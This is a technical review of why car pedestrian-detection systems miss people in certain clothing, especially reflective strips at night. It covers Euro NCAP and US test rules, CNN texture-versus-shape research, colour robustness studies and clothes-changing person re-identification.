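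| The car ignores radar without the camera's agreement | true of SMIRK, unknown for the tested cars |
| The car doesn't brake | measured on the track |

### Other ways to see a person

Subaru's use of two cameras may also have helped. A nearby object appears in slightly different positions in the two images, and the size of the shift gives its distance. Software can use this to pick out a solid, upright object in the road before identifying it. High-contrast strips might make the two images easier to match. This explanation for one car's success is a guess, but the result shows that cameras can work well enough for all four outfits.

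Lidar measures distance more directly, by timing laser pulses, so it can record a body's shape at night without headlamps. Very reflective surfaces can cause trouble for lidar too, because a strong return may overload the sensor and create false points around the object. As the Uber crash showed, a car with lidar may still fail to brake, because braking also depends on how the software responds to an object it has registered.

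Thermal cameras record the heat objects give off, so a person usually stands out from a cooler street at night without headlamps. Reflective strips matter much less for these cameras, but a thick coat hides some of the body's warmth and a hot day reduces the contrast. Ono (2025) points out in *HitoMi-Cam* that many systems combining thermal and ordinary images feed both into a neural network that still looks for a human shape, so they may miss people in unusual postures.

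Ono, who works at Fujifilm, took the opposite approach and built a camera that detects clothing by the light it reflects rather than by shape. Cotton, polyester and wool reflect light in characteristic ways, especially just beyond visible red. The camera photographs a scene through four filters, for blue, green, red and very deep red light. A small neural network labels each pixel as clothing or not clothing from those four values alone, and the software draws a box around each patch of clothing. Ono trained the network on measurements of 84 kinds of clothing and 35 background materials. When he photographed the same 84 samples outdoors with the camera, it detected 71.

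He then compared it with several standard detectors. The figures below are average precision for his camera and for the largest of five YOLOv5 models:

| Scene | HitoMi-Cam | YOLOv5x |
|---|---|---|
| People in ordinary scenes | 34.0% | 97.8% |
| Simulated disaster rescue | 93.5% | 53.6% |
| One person rapidly changing posture | 95.7% | 97.6% |

The rescue result is less impressive than it looks. The scenes contained clothes laid on the ground, some of them wet, with no people inside. A detector trained to find people could reasonably be expected to miss an empty jacket, and YOLOv5 had no extra training for the task. Ono also chose his model from 42 training runs for its low number of false alarms, and counted a box as correct even if its overlap ratio with the labelled box was as low as 0.2.

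In ordinary scenes the camera often found just a shirt or just the trousers, merged people who stood close together, and missed clothes whose spectrum resembled the background. Ono therefore presents the camera as a complement to ordinary detectors. The two fail for different reasons, so together they could find people that one alone would miss.

However, this method wouldn't solve the problem with reflective strips at night, because it relies on how clothes reflect daylight. Ono had to photograph a white plate before each scene to correct for the lighting. Headlamps have a different spectrum from daylight, and LED lamps give off very little of the deep red light the camera needs.

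### One mannequin in one outfit

Better sensors cost money, and carmakers have little reason to pay for an ability that nobody tests. Kidd and Spivey make this argument about mannequins. Test organisations use mannequins built to common specifications, such as J3116 from the engineering body SAE International and the international standard ISO 19206-2. The specifications are meant to make a mannequin look like a person to various sensors, so they cover properties such as size, appearance and how the surface reflects infrared light and radar. But Kidd and Spivey say the specifications may also encourage "narrow design" of the software, and so limit how well it works on real roads.

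The test mannequin's usual black shirt and blue trousers aren't reflective, so a carmaker that tested only with this mannequin would learn nothing about reflective strips, however many times it repeated the test.

The rest of the test is just as controlled. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) takes its adult and child mannequins from ISO 19206-2. It requires a dry track, plain surroundings and, by day, at least 2,000 lux without strong shadows. The mannequin's speed may vary by no more than 0.2 km/h. The protocol also excludes some common features of real streets because they could disturb the sensors. Highly reflective surfaces must not appear in the general view ahead, and manhole covers and reflective studs must not lie near the car's path.

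Euro NCAP now accepts that this precision has a drawback. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues write that systems optimised for narrow test conditions can score highly and still do worse after small, realistic changes, and that evidence gathered while developing the new tests confirmed this. In trials with four vehicles, traffic cones beside the road or a parked car made some systems brake much less. The paper doesn't name any manufacturer or claim that one designed its system this way on purpose. A carmaker could end up with such a system unintentionally, by fixing only the faults that the official tests revealed.

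The AAA results fit this explanation only for the Accord. At night, the four cars together avoided the mannequin about as often when it wore work clothes as when it wore the standard outfit, so whatever their makers had done to pass tests with the standard outfit mostly worked for the work clothes too.

A narrow test explains why nobody noticed a detector's failure before the car went on sale, but it can't by itself explain why the detector fails. The cause may still be missing training images, a misleading cue or a poor camera image. A better test would reveal failures from all three causes, but not which cause was responsible.

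### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

In January 2026 Euro NCAP began to award points to cars that can handle variations on its standard tests. About 80% of the points for avoiding frontal collisions come from the standard tests, about 10% from harder speeds and impact positions, and about 10% from "robustness layers", each of which changes one thing about a standard test.

Some layers concern the car's decisions and control, such as having the pedestrian walk slightly faster or start closer to the road. For these, the manufacturer predicts how the car will perform, Euro NCAP picks one layer at random for each kind of test, and the laboratory checks the prediction on the track. Other layers concern perception, such as changes in rain, glare, roadside clutter or the pedestrian's appearance. For these, Euro NCAP relies mostly on the manufacturer's evidence.

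The 2026 scheme therefore does include clothing, as part of its appearance layer. The July 2026 version of the protocol defines this layer as the same type of road user with a different "colour, accessories, shape". The layer applies to every pedestrian test, but the protocol provides no track test for it. Euro NCAP can request track tests for some other perception layers, including headlamp glare and clutter.

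Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) details the changes that laboratories can test, down to the thickness of a traffic sign pole (7 cm), a traffic light pole (12 cm) and a street lamp (23 cm). It also covers bollards, bins, parked bicycles and a second pedestrian standing nearby, but none of its pedestrian tests changes the mannequin's clothes.

Euro NCAP had considered testing more variations. Palao and colleagues reproduce a working draft that lists "Reflective; Dark clothing" as examples of changed appearance in pedestrian tests. Their early trials also included a high-visibility jacket and a dark dress. Across all the trials, changing the target's speed, heading or starting position usually affected braking more than perception changes did, though some perception changes were critical for individual cars. Not every variation reached the final protocol, partly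 because some were hard to repeat reliably.

To claim the appearance layer for pedestrians under Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), a manufacturer submits at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds that show the system classifying pedestrians correctly. The template also has spaces for detection rates and distances driven, but manufacturers may leave fields blank if the information is unavailable or commercially sensitive. Its stated purpose is to check whether manufacturers have made reasonable efforts to validate the system, not to hold them to set figures. Three clips of people in unusual coats on a sunny day might be enough, because the template doesn't require any clip to show reflective clothing at night.

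The appearance layer also counts for only about 1% to 1.4% of each pedestrian test's score, because the seven to ten layers that apply to a test share about 10% of its points equally. A car could therefore fail to respond to reflective clothing and still get an excellent rating.

Palao and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. They concede that Euro NCAP isn't fully independent where it relies on manufacturers' evidence, and call this a transitional measure. They expect robustness to count for more in later versions, with the next major update planned for 2029. The scheme also has some support from industry. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, supports the layers, and its authors include staff of Toyota, Volvo and two insurers.

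### The American rule

In the United States, the law puts similar pressure on manufacturers. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. Cars must avoid hitting pedestrian mannequins in daylight and in darkness, where they are tested with both low and high beams. The original deadline for most manufacturers was September 2029. The industry's main trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

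The night tests are demanding, and a car like the CR-V, which didn't slow for any outfit on an unlit road with low beams, would need to improve a great deal to pass. But the rule's mannequins are based on ISO 19206-2 and wear the usual dark clothes, with no reflective version. Even if the rule takes effect unchanged, a car could comply and still fail to brake for a road worker in reflective clothing. AAA's *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection* encourages regulators and standards bodies to include more night tests with high-visibility clothing. Kidd and Spivey also want test organisations to consider outfits that change how conspicuous the mannequin is and its apparent shape.

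### Should the clothes vary?

Testers have good reasons to keep the mannequin the same. A rating is useful only if two laboratories that test the same car get the same result, and if buyers can compare cars. If one car were tested with a mannequin in a raincoat and another with one in a T-shirt, a difference in their scores might be due to the clothing. Manufacturers also need to know what they have to achieve, especially when a failed test can keep a car off the market. *Evaluating Vehicle Response Through Non-Traditional Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Scenarios* (2024) notes that standardised tests make it possible to compare systems but leave out many situations that could occur on the road.

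Reflective strips lose brightness with wear and washing, and their appearance depends on each car's headlamps and camera position. A laboratory would need to specify where the strips go and measure how much light they return, which is extra work but no harder in principle than specifying the thickness of a pole.

The amount of extra testing is a more serious objection. Euro NCAP's protocol includes ten kinds of pedestrian test, each with at least five runs, so each car needs at least 50 runs. Repeating them all with the mannequin in a second outfit would double that. Palao and colleagues say more than 120 vehicles were assessed in 2025, so a second set for all of them would add at least 6,000 runs a year.

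Euro NCAP could avoid most of this with the method it already uses for walking speed and starting position. It could publish a list of precisely specified outfits and draw one at random for each kind of test to replace the standard clothes. Only a failure would require another run. Every manufacturer would face the same list, and none could prepare for just one outfit.

A random draw would miss some weaknesses. Suppose the list has eight outfits and a car fails with only one of them, and only at night. Four of the ten kinds of pedestrian test take place at night, so the chance of drawing that outfit at least once is

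$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^4 \approx 41\%.$$

With only the standard mannequin, the chance is zero. Since the evidence already points to reflective clothing at night, Euro NCAP could also require that combination and choose the others at random.

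## Whether colour, texture or outline matters most

Choosing outfits at random would show that a car misses people in some clothes, but not whether colour, texture or outline is the cause. Knowing the cause would help to choose between the explanations. If a bulky coat causes misses whatever its colour, the detector is relying on the form of the body, as it should, and its training images probably included too few bulky coats. If a new surface pattern on an unchanged body causes misses, the detector has been relying on something other than form. If red cloth causes misses but green cloth of the same brightness doesn't, the camera is unlikely to be the cause, because it records both about equally well.

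Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, not from pedestrian detectors.

### A cat with elephant skin

The elephant-skinned cat that standard classifiers label as an elephant comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), whose experiment started a long argument. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagree. Each image combined the shape of an object from one of 16 classes, such as cats, cars and bottles, with a texture from one of those classes. "Shape" here includes inner contours, such as the line between an arm and the chest, as well as the outline.

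People and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan a picture with small filters, classified the same images. People had 300 milliseconds to look at each image and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't favour shape or texture.

If $S$ is the number of answers that name the class of the shape and $T$ the number that name the class of the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{S}{S+T}.$$

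A value below 50% means that the network has a texture bias. The results were far apart:

| Who or what classified the images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled images | 81% |

For the last row, Geirhos and colleagues restyled every picture in ImageNet to look like a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. The network's design stayed the same, so the texture bias must have come largely from the training images. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the network trained only on restyled images was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the standard one.

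They also showed why networks might rely on texture, which is often enough by itself to classify ImageNet pictures. Networks that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of almost anything, had the right class among their top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When the researchers trained and tested the same kind of network on restyled pictures, the figure was 10.0%.

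Geirhos and colleagues also tested detection by building detectors on differently trained networks and measuring average precision on a standard collection of everyday objects. The standard network gave 70.7%. A network trained on both ordinary and restyled pictures gave 74.0%, and extra training on ordinary pictures raised this to 75.1%. Geirhos and colleagues credit the gain to shape, which makes sense because detection means drawing boxes around whole objects. But the network trained only on restyled pictures, the one with the 81% shape bias, gave 70.6%, no better than the standard network, so the gain may come as much from the variety of the training pictures as from shape.

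### Crops, blur and distorted colours

The formula for shape bias leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested their own ResNet-50 on images from the same experiment. It named the shape in 11.7% of cases and the texture in 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%. It named something else in the remaining 40%. A low shape bias therefore doesn't mean that the network reliably identified the texture.

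Hermann and colleagues first checked whether CNNs have trouble learning shapes. They trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using shape as the label in one run and texture in another. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture, so their usual bias towards texture had to come from something else in ordinary training.

"The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks" traced much of this bias to data augmentation, the routine altering of training images to add variety. One common method crops a random piece of the image, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A piece of a cat that small may contain only fur, yet its label is still "cat", so training rewards the network for recognising fur. Cropping around the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to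 70.7%.

Randomly distorting the colours of half the training pictures, by contrast, raised shape bias to 25.8% without any loss of accuracy. When the researchers also added blur and noise, kept at least 64% of each picture when cropping, applied these alterations more often and trained for longer, shape bias reached 62.2% but accuracy dropped to 71.1%.

The simplest version of the coverage explanation doesn't easily account for this result, because the same photographs produced a texture-biased or a shape-biased network depending on how the researchers cropped and distorted them. A supporter of better coverage could answer that a blurred cat with odd colours is a new appearance, and it's hard to separate altering old examples from adding new ones. Either way, a developer can change which cues a network relies on without collecting more pictures.

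### Taking one feature away

Hermann and colleagues accepted that standard CNNs are texture-biased and looked for the cause. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the finding. They object that the "textures" in the conflict images also carry colours and bits of contour, so a model whose answer matches the texture may be responding to those. The texture fills the background as well as the object, so it covers a larger area than the shape. The icons that people clicked on showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

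Their own test removes one feature at a time from ordinary photographs and measures how much accuracy is left. To remove the overall shape, they cut each picture into a grid of 3 by 3 pieces and shuffled them. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as paws and wheels. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduced the texture, and converting the picture to greyscale removed the colour. They gave 800 pictures from 16 classes to 20 people and a range of networks. The figures are shares of each one's accuracy on the original pictures:

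| | Overall shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four-fifths of its accuracy when images had little texture, but only slightly more than a quarter when shuffling the image broke up its parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that they rely on it much less when they are trained better.

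The comparison between columns is less fair than it looks, because the removals weren't equally thorough. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling on the 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. Some of the gap between 79.5% and 27.6% must come from this difference. A stronger filter wouldn't solve the problem, because it would blur the shapes too. Ordinary blurring cut texture to 35% but also cut shape to 66%. Shuffling also adds straight edges where the pieces meet, and these could confuse a network. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced features but could not eliminate them. Comparisons within a column are safer, and in every column the basic ResNet-50 did worse than people.

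Local shape may be the most useful idea for understanding reflective strips. The strips that Kidd and Spivey added to black clothes hardly changed the mannequin's outline, but at night they created bright new edges across its limbs. These edges might cause a detector that recognises people by the contours of knees and shoulders to fail, even if it ignores colour and fabric. Nobody has tested this on the cars concerned.

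Pedestrian detectors may not rely on the same features as classifiers of everyday objects. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on medical images, it depended more on colour, and when they trained it on aerial and satellite images, it depended more on texture. The features a network uses depend on its task and images, and street scenes at night look very different from photographs of cats and bottles.

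### How both tests can be right

A made-up network shows how the two tests can disagree. It gives each class points and picks the class with the most. Shape gives the right class 2 points in every photograph. Texture adds 3 points in the 40 out of 100 photographs where fur or feathers are clearly visible, and none in the other 60.

If a researcher removes the texture, shape still gives the right class 2 points every time, so the network gets all 100 photographs right. If the researcher removes the shape, it gets only 40 right. By this test, the network depends mainly on shape. But if an image combines a cat's shape with clear elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2. The network answers "elephant" in every such conflict, so its shape bias is 0%.

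Geirhos and colleagues used only texture pictures that all four networks had already classified correctly, so the textures in their conflict images were unusually clear. Their test measures which cue the networks follow when shape and texture are both strong. Burgert and colleagues instead measured how much accuracy depends on each cue in ordinary photographs, which may lack a clear texture.

Clothes can remove texture or add a misleading one. A plain dark coat at night removes it, and the hypothetical network would handle that case perfectly. A coat with a leaf print adds the texture of foliage, and the same network would label the wearer a bush. Good results with plain clothes are therefore weak evidence that a network will recognise people in patterned ones.

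A recent experiment replaces the surface of real objects. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, used an image generator to change the colour or the material of the largest object in a photograph while keeping its shape. They then tested 13 segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. The score is the overlap ratio between the predicted and the labelled area, averaged over classes:

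| Image collection | Regenerated without changes | New colour | New material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 83.2% | 80.5% | 60.0% |
| COCO | 43.9% | 41.9% | 39.2% |

A new material did more than eight times as much damage as a new colour on Pascal, and a little over twice as much on COCO. Yin and colleagues write that all models were more vulnerable to new materials than to the other changes of appearance they tried, but their averages support this only for Pascal. On COCO, changes of weather and artistic style did more harm than new materials.

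These materials included metal, wood and stone. Changing a pedestrian's clothes from wool to nylon alters their appearance much less than giving a bus a stone surface, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to clothing. To remove faulty edits, the researchers also discarded areas of edited pictures where a separate model did far better or far worse than usual, which may have removed some genuine failures too. Still, the result fits the view that surface matters more than colour, and it comes from models that have to locate objects as well as name them.

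### Colour on its own

Colour is the easiest of these properties to change in a picture without altering anything else. When Geirhos and colleagues tested greyscale pictures, both people and networks recognised nearly every object. However, the researchers used only pictures that all four networks had identified correctly in colour, which excluded borderline cases where colour might have affected whether the object was recognised.

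In *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, De and Pedersen (2021) altered the colours of 49,101 ImageNet photographs. Removing all saturation, which leaves a grey picture, cut ResNet's accuracy from 78.3% to 67.4%. Reducing each picture to 64 colours lowered it only to 76.5%. Keeping only the blue part of the image cut accuracy to 18.6%, and the networks labelled many of these blue pictures as jellyfish, other underwater things or night scenes.

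The drop to 67.4% probably overstates the importance of colour. De and Pedersen removed saturation by giving each pixel the brightness of its strongest colour channel. This turns both a pure red jacket and a white wall white, so it removes the brightness contrast between them as well as the colour. An ordinary greyscale conversion would keep the jacket darker. The task was also harder than Burgert and colleagues' task, with 1,000 classes instead of 16. Colour helps more in telling similar bird species apart than in telling a bird from a bottle, and detecting people is more like telling a bird from a bottle.

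In the blue pictures, the colour covers the whole scene, as coloured light would. The jellyfish labels suggest that the networks misread the blue as a sign of being underwater. A blue coat in an ordinary street wouldn't have the same effect. A larger network, EfficientNet-B7, did better with both changes, falling from 84.8% to 79.7% for grey pictures and 61.6% for blue ones.

Some researchers build tolerance to colour into the network instead of training it on more colours. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) describes networks that apply each filter in several versions, with the hue rotated by a fixed step each time. A network that learns a filter for red stripes therefore also has versions for stripes of other hues, without learning them separately. When the researchers shifted the hues of test pictures, these networks performed better than ordinary ones on every collection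 they tried. The method adds hardly any parameters, but a small ResNet with three hue rotations throughout needs 10.3 billion multiplications per picture instead of 3.6 billion.

However, shifting the hue doesn't turn a black coat into a white one, which is the change that matters most on a dark road. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) extends the idea to saturation and brightness, which makes it more relevant to clothing. Its experiments include handwritten digits and simple three-dimensional shapes, so the method's value for finding pedestrians is still unknown.

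### Recoloured cars and missing coats

*ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a method that changes the hue, saturation and brightness of a single detected object in a street scene several times, running the detector again after each change. Confidence scores stayed stable for reliable detections but fluctuated considerably for doubtful ones. Colour may therefore cause missed detections mainly among people whose confidence scores are already close to the detection threshold.

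A smaller test in *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) used a picture in which a detector had missed a car. The detector still missed the car after the researchers turned it red and then blue, so the original colour wasn't the only cause. But a test on one car can't show how often colour matters. It also can't show whether a new colour would make the detector miss a car it had previously found, because it had already missed this one.

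One way to test the effect of clothing colour would be to recolour only pedestrians' clothes in thousands of street images and count the misses. Published tests of this kind seem to be rare. One obstacle is that most labels mark the whole person, so software that recolours the marked area changes skin and hair too. *ObjectTransforms* avoided recolouring pedestrians for this reason and generated artificial ones instead. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used a simulator to compare pedestrians in similar clothes and found that gender and skin tone made little difference, while the detector consistently did worse with children. The researchers then asked how clothing affects the scores, but had no data on the same person in different types and colours of clothes.

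Transport Canada's track tests, which found no significant effect of clothing colour by day, are the most direct evidence on people so far. The experiments with photographs also suggest that colour has little effect, as long as changing it doesn't remove the contrast between the object and its surroundings.

### Legs, elbows and hidden knees

The best evidence on outline comes from real pedestrian detectors. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight of them on European street images, with labels showing whether each of 17 points on a pedestrian's body was visible. For each point, they compared the miss rate for pedestrians with that point hidden and for those with it in view. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of all pedestrians on average. The miss rate was higher when a point was hidden, by an average of 21.1 percentage points for points on the lower body (hip, knee or ankle),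 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

Detectors evidently depend heavily on legs, but the comparison with the head is misleading. A point counts as hidden even when the person's own body hides it, so the eyes and nose of anyone facing away from the camera count as hidden even though the head is in plain view. The small figure for the head therefore doesn't show that a hood or a large hat would have little effect on detection.

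Legs, by contrast, are usually hidden behind something, often a parked car, that covers much of the body. The scoring rule may add to the effect. If the labelled box covers the whole person, including the hidden part, but the detector's box covers only the visible upper 45%, the overlap ratio is 0.45. This counts as a miss under the usual limit of 0.5, even though the detector found the person. Hiding only the head would leave a ratio well over 0.8.

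This could partly explain why a hidden left ankle raised the miss rate of YOLOv12-S, a general-purpose detector, by 32.7 points before extra training on the CityPersons pedestrian images and by 20.9 points afterwards. CityPersons labels cover the whole body even where part of it is hidden, so the extra training may simply have taught the detector to draw full-length boxes. It may instead have taught the detector to make better use of heads and shoulders, and the miss rates aren't enough to tell which happened.

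The posture results are easier to apply to clothes because they don't depend on anything covering the body. Detectors missed people with parallel legs an average of 6.8 points more often than people with bent or open legs. They missed people with straight elbows 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow, and people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. Parallel legs, straight elbows and a side view each tend to make a person's outline narrower and plainer. The differences stayed much the same when the researchers looked only at pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, so distance didn't explain them.

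The elbow results are a problem for the coverage explanation. Three-quarters of the pedestrians in these images had straight elbows, yet detectors missed them more often than those with a bent elbow. If the training images had similar proportions, the more common pose was harder to detect, possibly because a bent elbow is a more distinctive shape. Parallel legs fit the coverage explanation better, since only 39% of the pedestrians had them.

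A long coat closes the gap between the legs without shortening the person, so its effect is probably nearer the 6.8 points for parallel legs than the 21.1 points for a hidden lower body. Even 6.8 points would mean missing about one more person in every 15.

Ono's test of a standard detector on rescue scenes also shows what happens without a human outline. The detector mostly labelled a small target that wasn't shaped like a human "dog", with high confidence, and only occasionally identified a larger simulated person. The targets were clothing, so familiar fabric didn't make up for the missing human shape.

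### A test that could settle it

None of these experiments varies colour, reflectivity and outline separately on the same detector, and only such a test could rank the three. A track test could do this quite simply with eight outfits for the mannequin, combining dark or light cloth, retroreflective strips or none, and padding under the jacket or none.

The outfits without reflective strips should have strips of dull grey tape of the same width. The two kinds of strip would look almost the same by day, but only the reflective ones would shine in headlamps at night. If the dull tape also caused misses, the cause would be the pattern. If only the reflective strips caused misses, the cause would be their brightness, either because the camera records the body badly or because the detector associates bright bands with something other than people. AAA's results for the Honda Accord already suggest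 that brightness is the cause.

Testing all eight combinations also takes fewer runs than changing one property at a time. With ten runs per outfit, or 80 in all, every comparison uses every run: 40 with dark cloth against 40 with light cloth, 40 with shining strips against 40 with dull ones, and 40 with padding against 40 without. Changing one property at a time from a single standard outfit would take 160 runs to get 40 on each side. It also can't show whether strips do less harm on light cloth than on black, which testing all eight would.

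The testers would need access to the detector's confidence scores and the images from the car's camera. A drop in the score from 0.9 to 0.6 is a warning that wouldn't show up in a count of collisions. Researchers could also edit the images, for instance by painting out the strips, and run the detector on them again.

Simulation could add many more distances and postures. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a simulated dataset of 7,394 street images that records each pedestrian's distance, how much of the body is visible and which digital figure was used. If such a dataset also recorded the cloth, the reflective strips and the bulk of the clothes separately, researchers could compare figures that differ in only one property. They would first have to check that the simulated strips shine in headlamps as real ones do, because that shine is the property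 most suspected of affecting detection.

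## Recognising the same person after a change of clothes

Person re-identification is the task of matching images of the same person across cameras or times. Researchers have used it to measure directly how much networks rely on clothing, by testing them on the same people in the same clothes and in different ones. Some of the training data also include changes of clothes, so the results help to show whether errors come from a lack of such examples or from misleading cues.

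### Ranking a gallery

The system starts with a picture of the person to be found, called the query, and a collection of pictures from other cameras, called the gallery. A network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for pictures of the same person. The networks in *MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) produce 1,024 numbers per picture. If all embeddings are scaled to length 1, the similarity between a query $q$ and a gallery picture $g$ is

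$$s(q,g) = \sum_i q_i\, g_i,$$

which is 1 when the two lists are identical. The system then sorts the gallery by similarity. The people in the test never appear in training, so the network can't memorise them and has to learn what makes two pictures show the same person.

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-ranked picture shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) depends on the ranks of all the pictures of that person. If the right person's two gallery pictures come first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, so the average precision for that query is 75%, even though the query is a complete success by rank-1 accuracy. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all queries.

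### One person, one outfit

*When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes* (2020) lists five widely used datasets, including Market-1501 and CUHK03, none of which contains a change of clothes. Qian, Wang and colleagues explain in *Long-Term Cloth-Changing Person Re-identification* (2020) that the popular datasets show each person within a short period on a single day. The faces are too small to be useful, so networks trained on these pictures rely mainly on clothes.

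When each person in a dataset wears the same outfit in every picture, a network can identify people by their clothes. It can label every picture of Anna correctly by recognising her red coat, so training does not push it to learn the shape of her shoulders. Relying on clothes causes errors in such a dataset only when two people dress alike.

Relying on clothes is sensible when searching for someone within one day, but it becomes a shortcut when someone uses the system to find Anna a week later, when she may be wearing different clothes.

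### How far accuracy falls

*Person Re-identification by Contour Sketch under Moderate Clothing Change* (Yang, Wu and Zheng, 2020) introduced PRCC, a dataset of 33,698 pictures of 221 people. Cameras A and B recorded each person in the same clothes in different rooms, and camera C recorded them on another day in different clothes. The researchers tested on 71 people, with one camera A picture of each in the gallery and the pictures from B and C as queries, so guessing would give a rank-1 accuracy of 1.4%.

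Qian and colleagues' dataset, LTCC, has 17,138 pictures of 152 people in 478 outfits, taken by 12 cameras in an office building over two months. Its standard test includes matches in both the same and changed clothes, so it is easier than the test with only changed clothes.

Both teams compared the standard ResNet-50 with a model of their own. Yang and colleagues' model sees only a sketch of the edges in each picture, without colour. Qian and colleagues' model uses the positions of 13 body points to separate body shape from clothing. These are the rank-1 results:

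| Dataset and model | Same clothes (PRCC) or mixed (LTCC) | Changed clothes |
|---|---|---|
| PRCC, ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 19.4% |
| PRCC, sketch model | 64.2% | 34.4% |
| LTCC, ResNet-50 | 58.8% | 20.1% |
| LTCC, body-shape model | 71.4% | 26.2% |

On PRCC, ResNet-50 lost about three-quarters of its accuracy when people changed clothes. The sketch model did worse than ResNet-50 when clothes stayed the same, because it doesn't use colour, but much better when they changed. The sketch model still lost nearly half its accuracy, so reliance on colour can't be the only cause. New clothes also change the edges in a picture, and the pictures from camera C differ in lighting and viewpoint as well as clothing.

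Clothing also affected accuracy on camera C's pictures, which was lower when people had changed more of their outfit. PCB, a standard re-identification method, reached 24.5% for the 23 people who had changed only their upper-body clothes. For the 12 who had also changed their lower-body clothes and something else, such as shoes or a haircut, it reached 9.6%.

Yang and colleagues also tested each half of the body separately for the 23 people with a new top. The upper half alone gave 2.0%, hardly better than guessing, while the lower half alone gave 27.2%, slightly better than the whole body. Ignoring the new top therefore helped a little, as one would expect if it led the system to match the wrong people, but a difference of less than 3 points among 23 people is weak evidence.

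### Penalising features that reveal the outfit

One way to reduce a network's reliance on clothes is to penalise it during training when someone's clothes can be identified from its embeddings. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (Gu, Chang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a clothes-based adversarial loss, where "adversarial" means that two parts of the system have opposing goals.

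The first part is a clothes classifier, which tries to tell from an embedding which outfit the picture shows. Every outfit of every person counts as a separate class, so Anna's red coat and Ben's identical red coat have different labels. The second part is the main network, which produces the embeddings. Each training step has two stages:

1. The clothes classifier learns to recognise outfits from the current embeddings, while the main network stays fixed.
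2. The classifier stays fixed, and the main network learns to identify the person while making that person's outfits hard to tell apart.

The penalty for one picture in the second stage is

$$L = -\sum_{c \,\in\, \text{own}} q_c \ln \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{e^{s_c/\tau} + \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{others}} e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $s_c$ is the similarity between the picture's embedding and the classifier's stored pattern for outfit $c$. "Own" means all the outfits of the person in the picture, and "others" means everyone else's. The constant $\tau$, which Gu and colleagues set to 1/16, magnifies differences in similarity. In the simplest version, a person's $K$ outfits have equal weights, so $q_c = 1/K$. The penalty is small only if the embedding is closer to each of the person's outfits, including those that aren't in the picture, than to other people's.

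Suppose Anna has a red coat and a blue one, Ben has one outfit, and the picture shows Anna in red. These invented similarities show what the penalty does:

| Embedding | Anna's red coat | Anna's blue coat | Ben's outfit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reveals the coat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| hides the coat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The second embedding still identifies Anna but no longer shows which coat she is wearing.

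In practice, Gu and colleagues gave the outfit in the picture most of the weight (95% for a person with two outfits), because more equal weights tended to reduce accuracy when people hadn't changed clothes. With these weights, the first embedding's penalty is 0.035, still about twenty times the second's.

A simpler idea would be to reward the main network whenever the classifier fails. But each outfit belongs to one person, so an embedding that hides every outfit also hides who the person is. Gu and colleagues tested this version, and also one that trained the main network to recognise outfits. All four versions used ResNet-50 and the same images:

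| Training | PRCC, same clothes | PRCC, changed clothes | LTCC, changed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| identify the person only | 99.8% | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| also recognise outfits | 99.5% | 33.1% | 21.9% |
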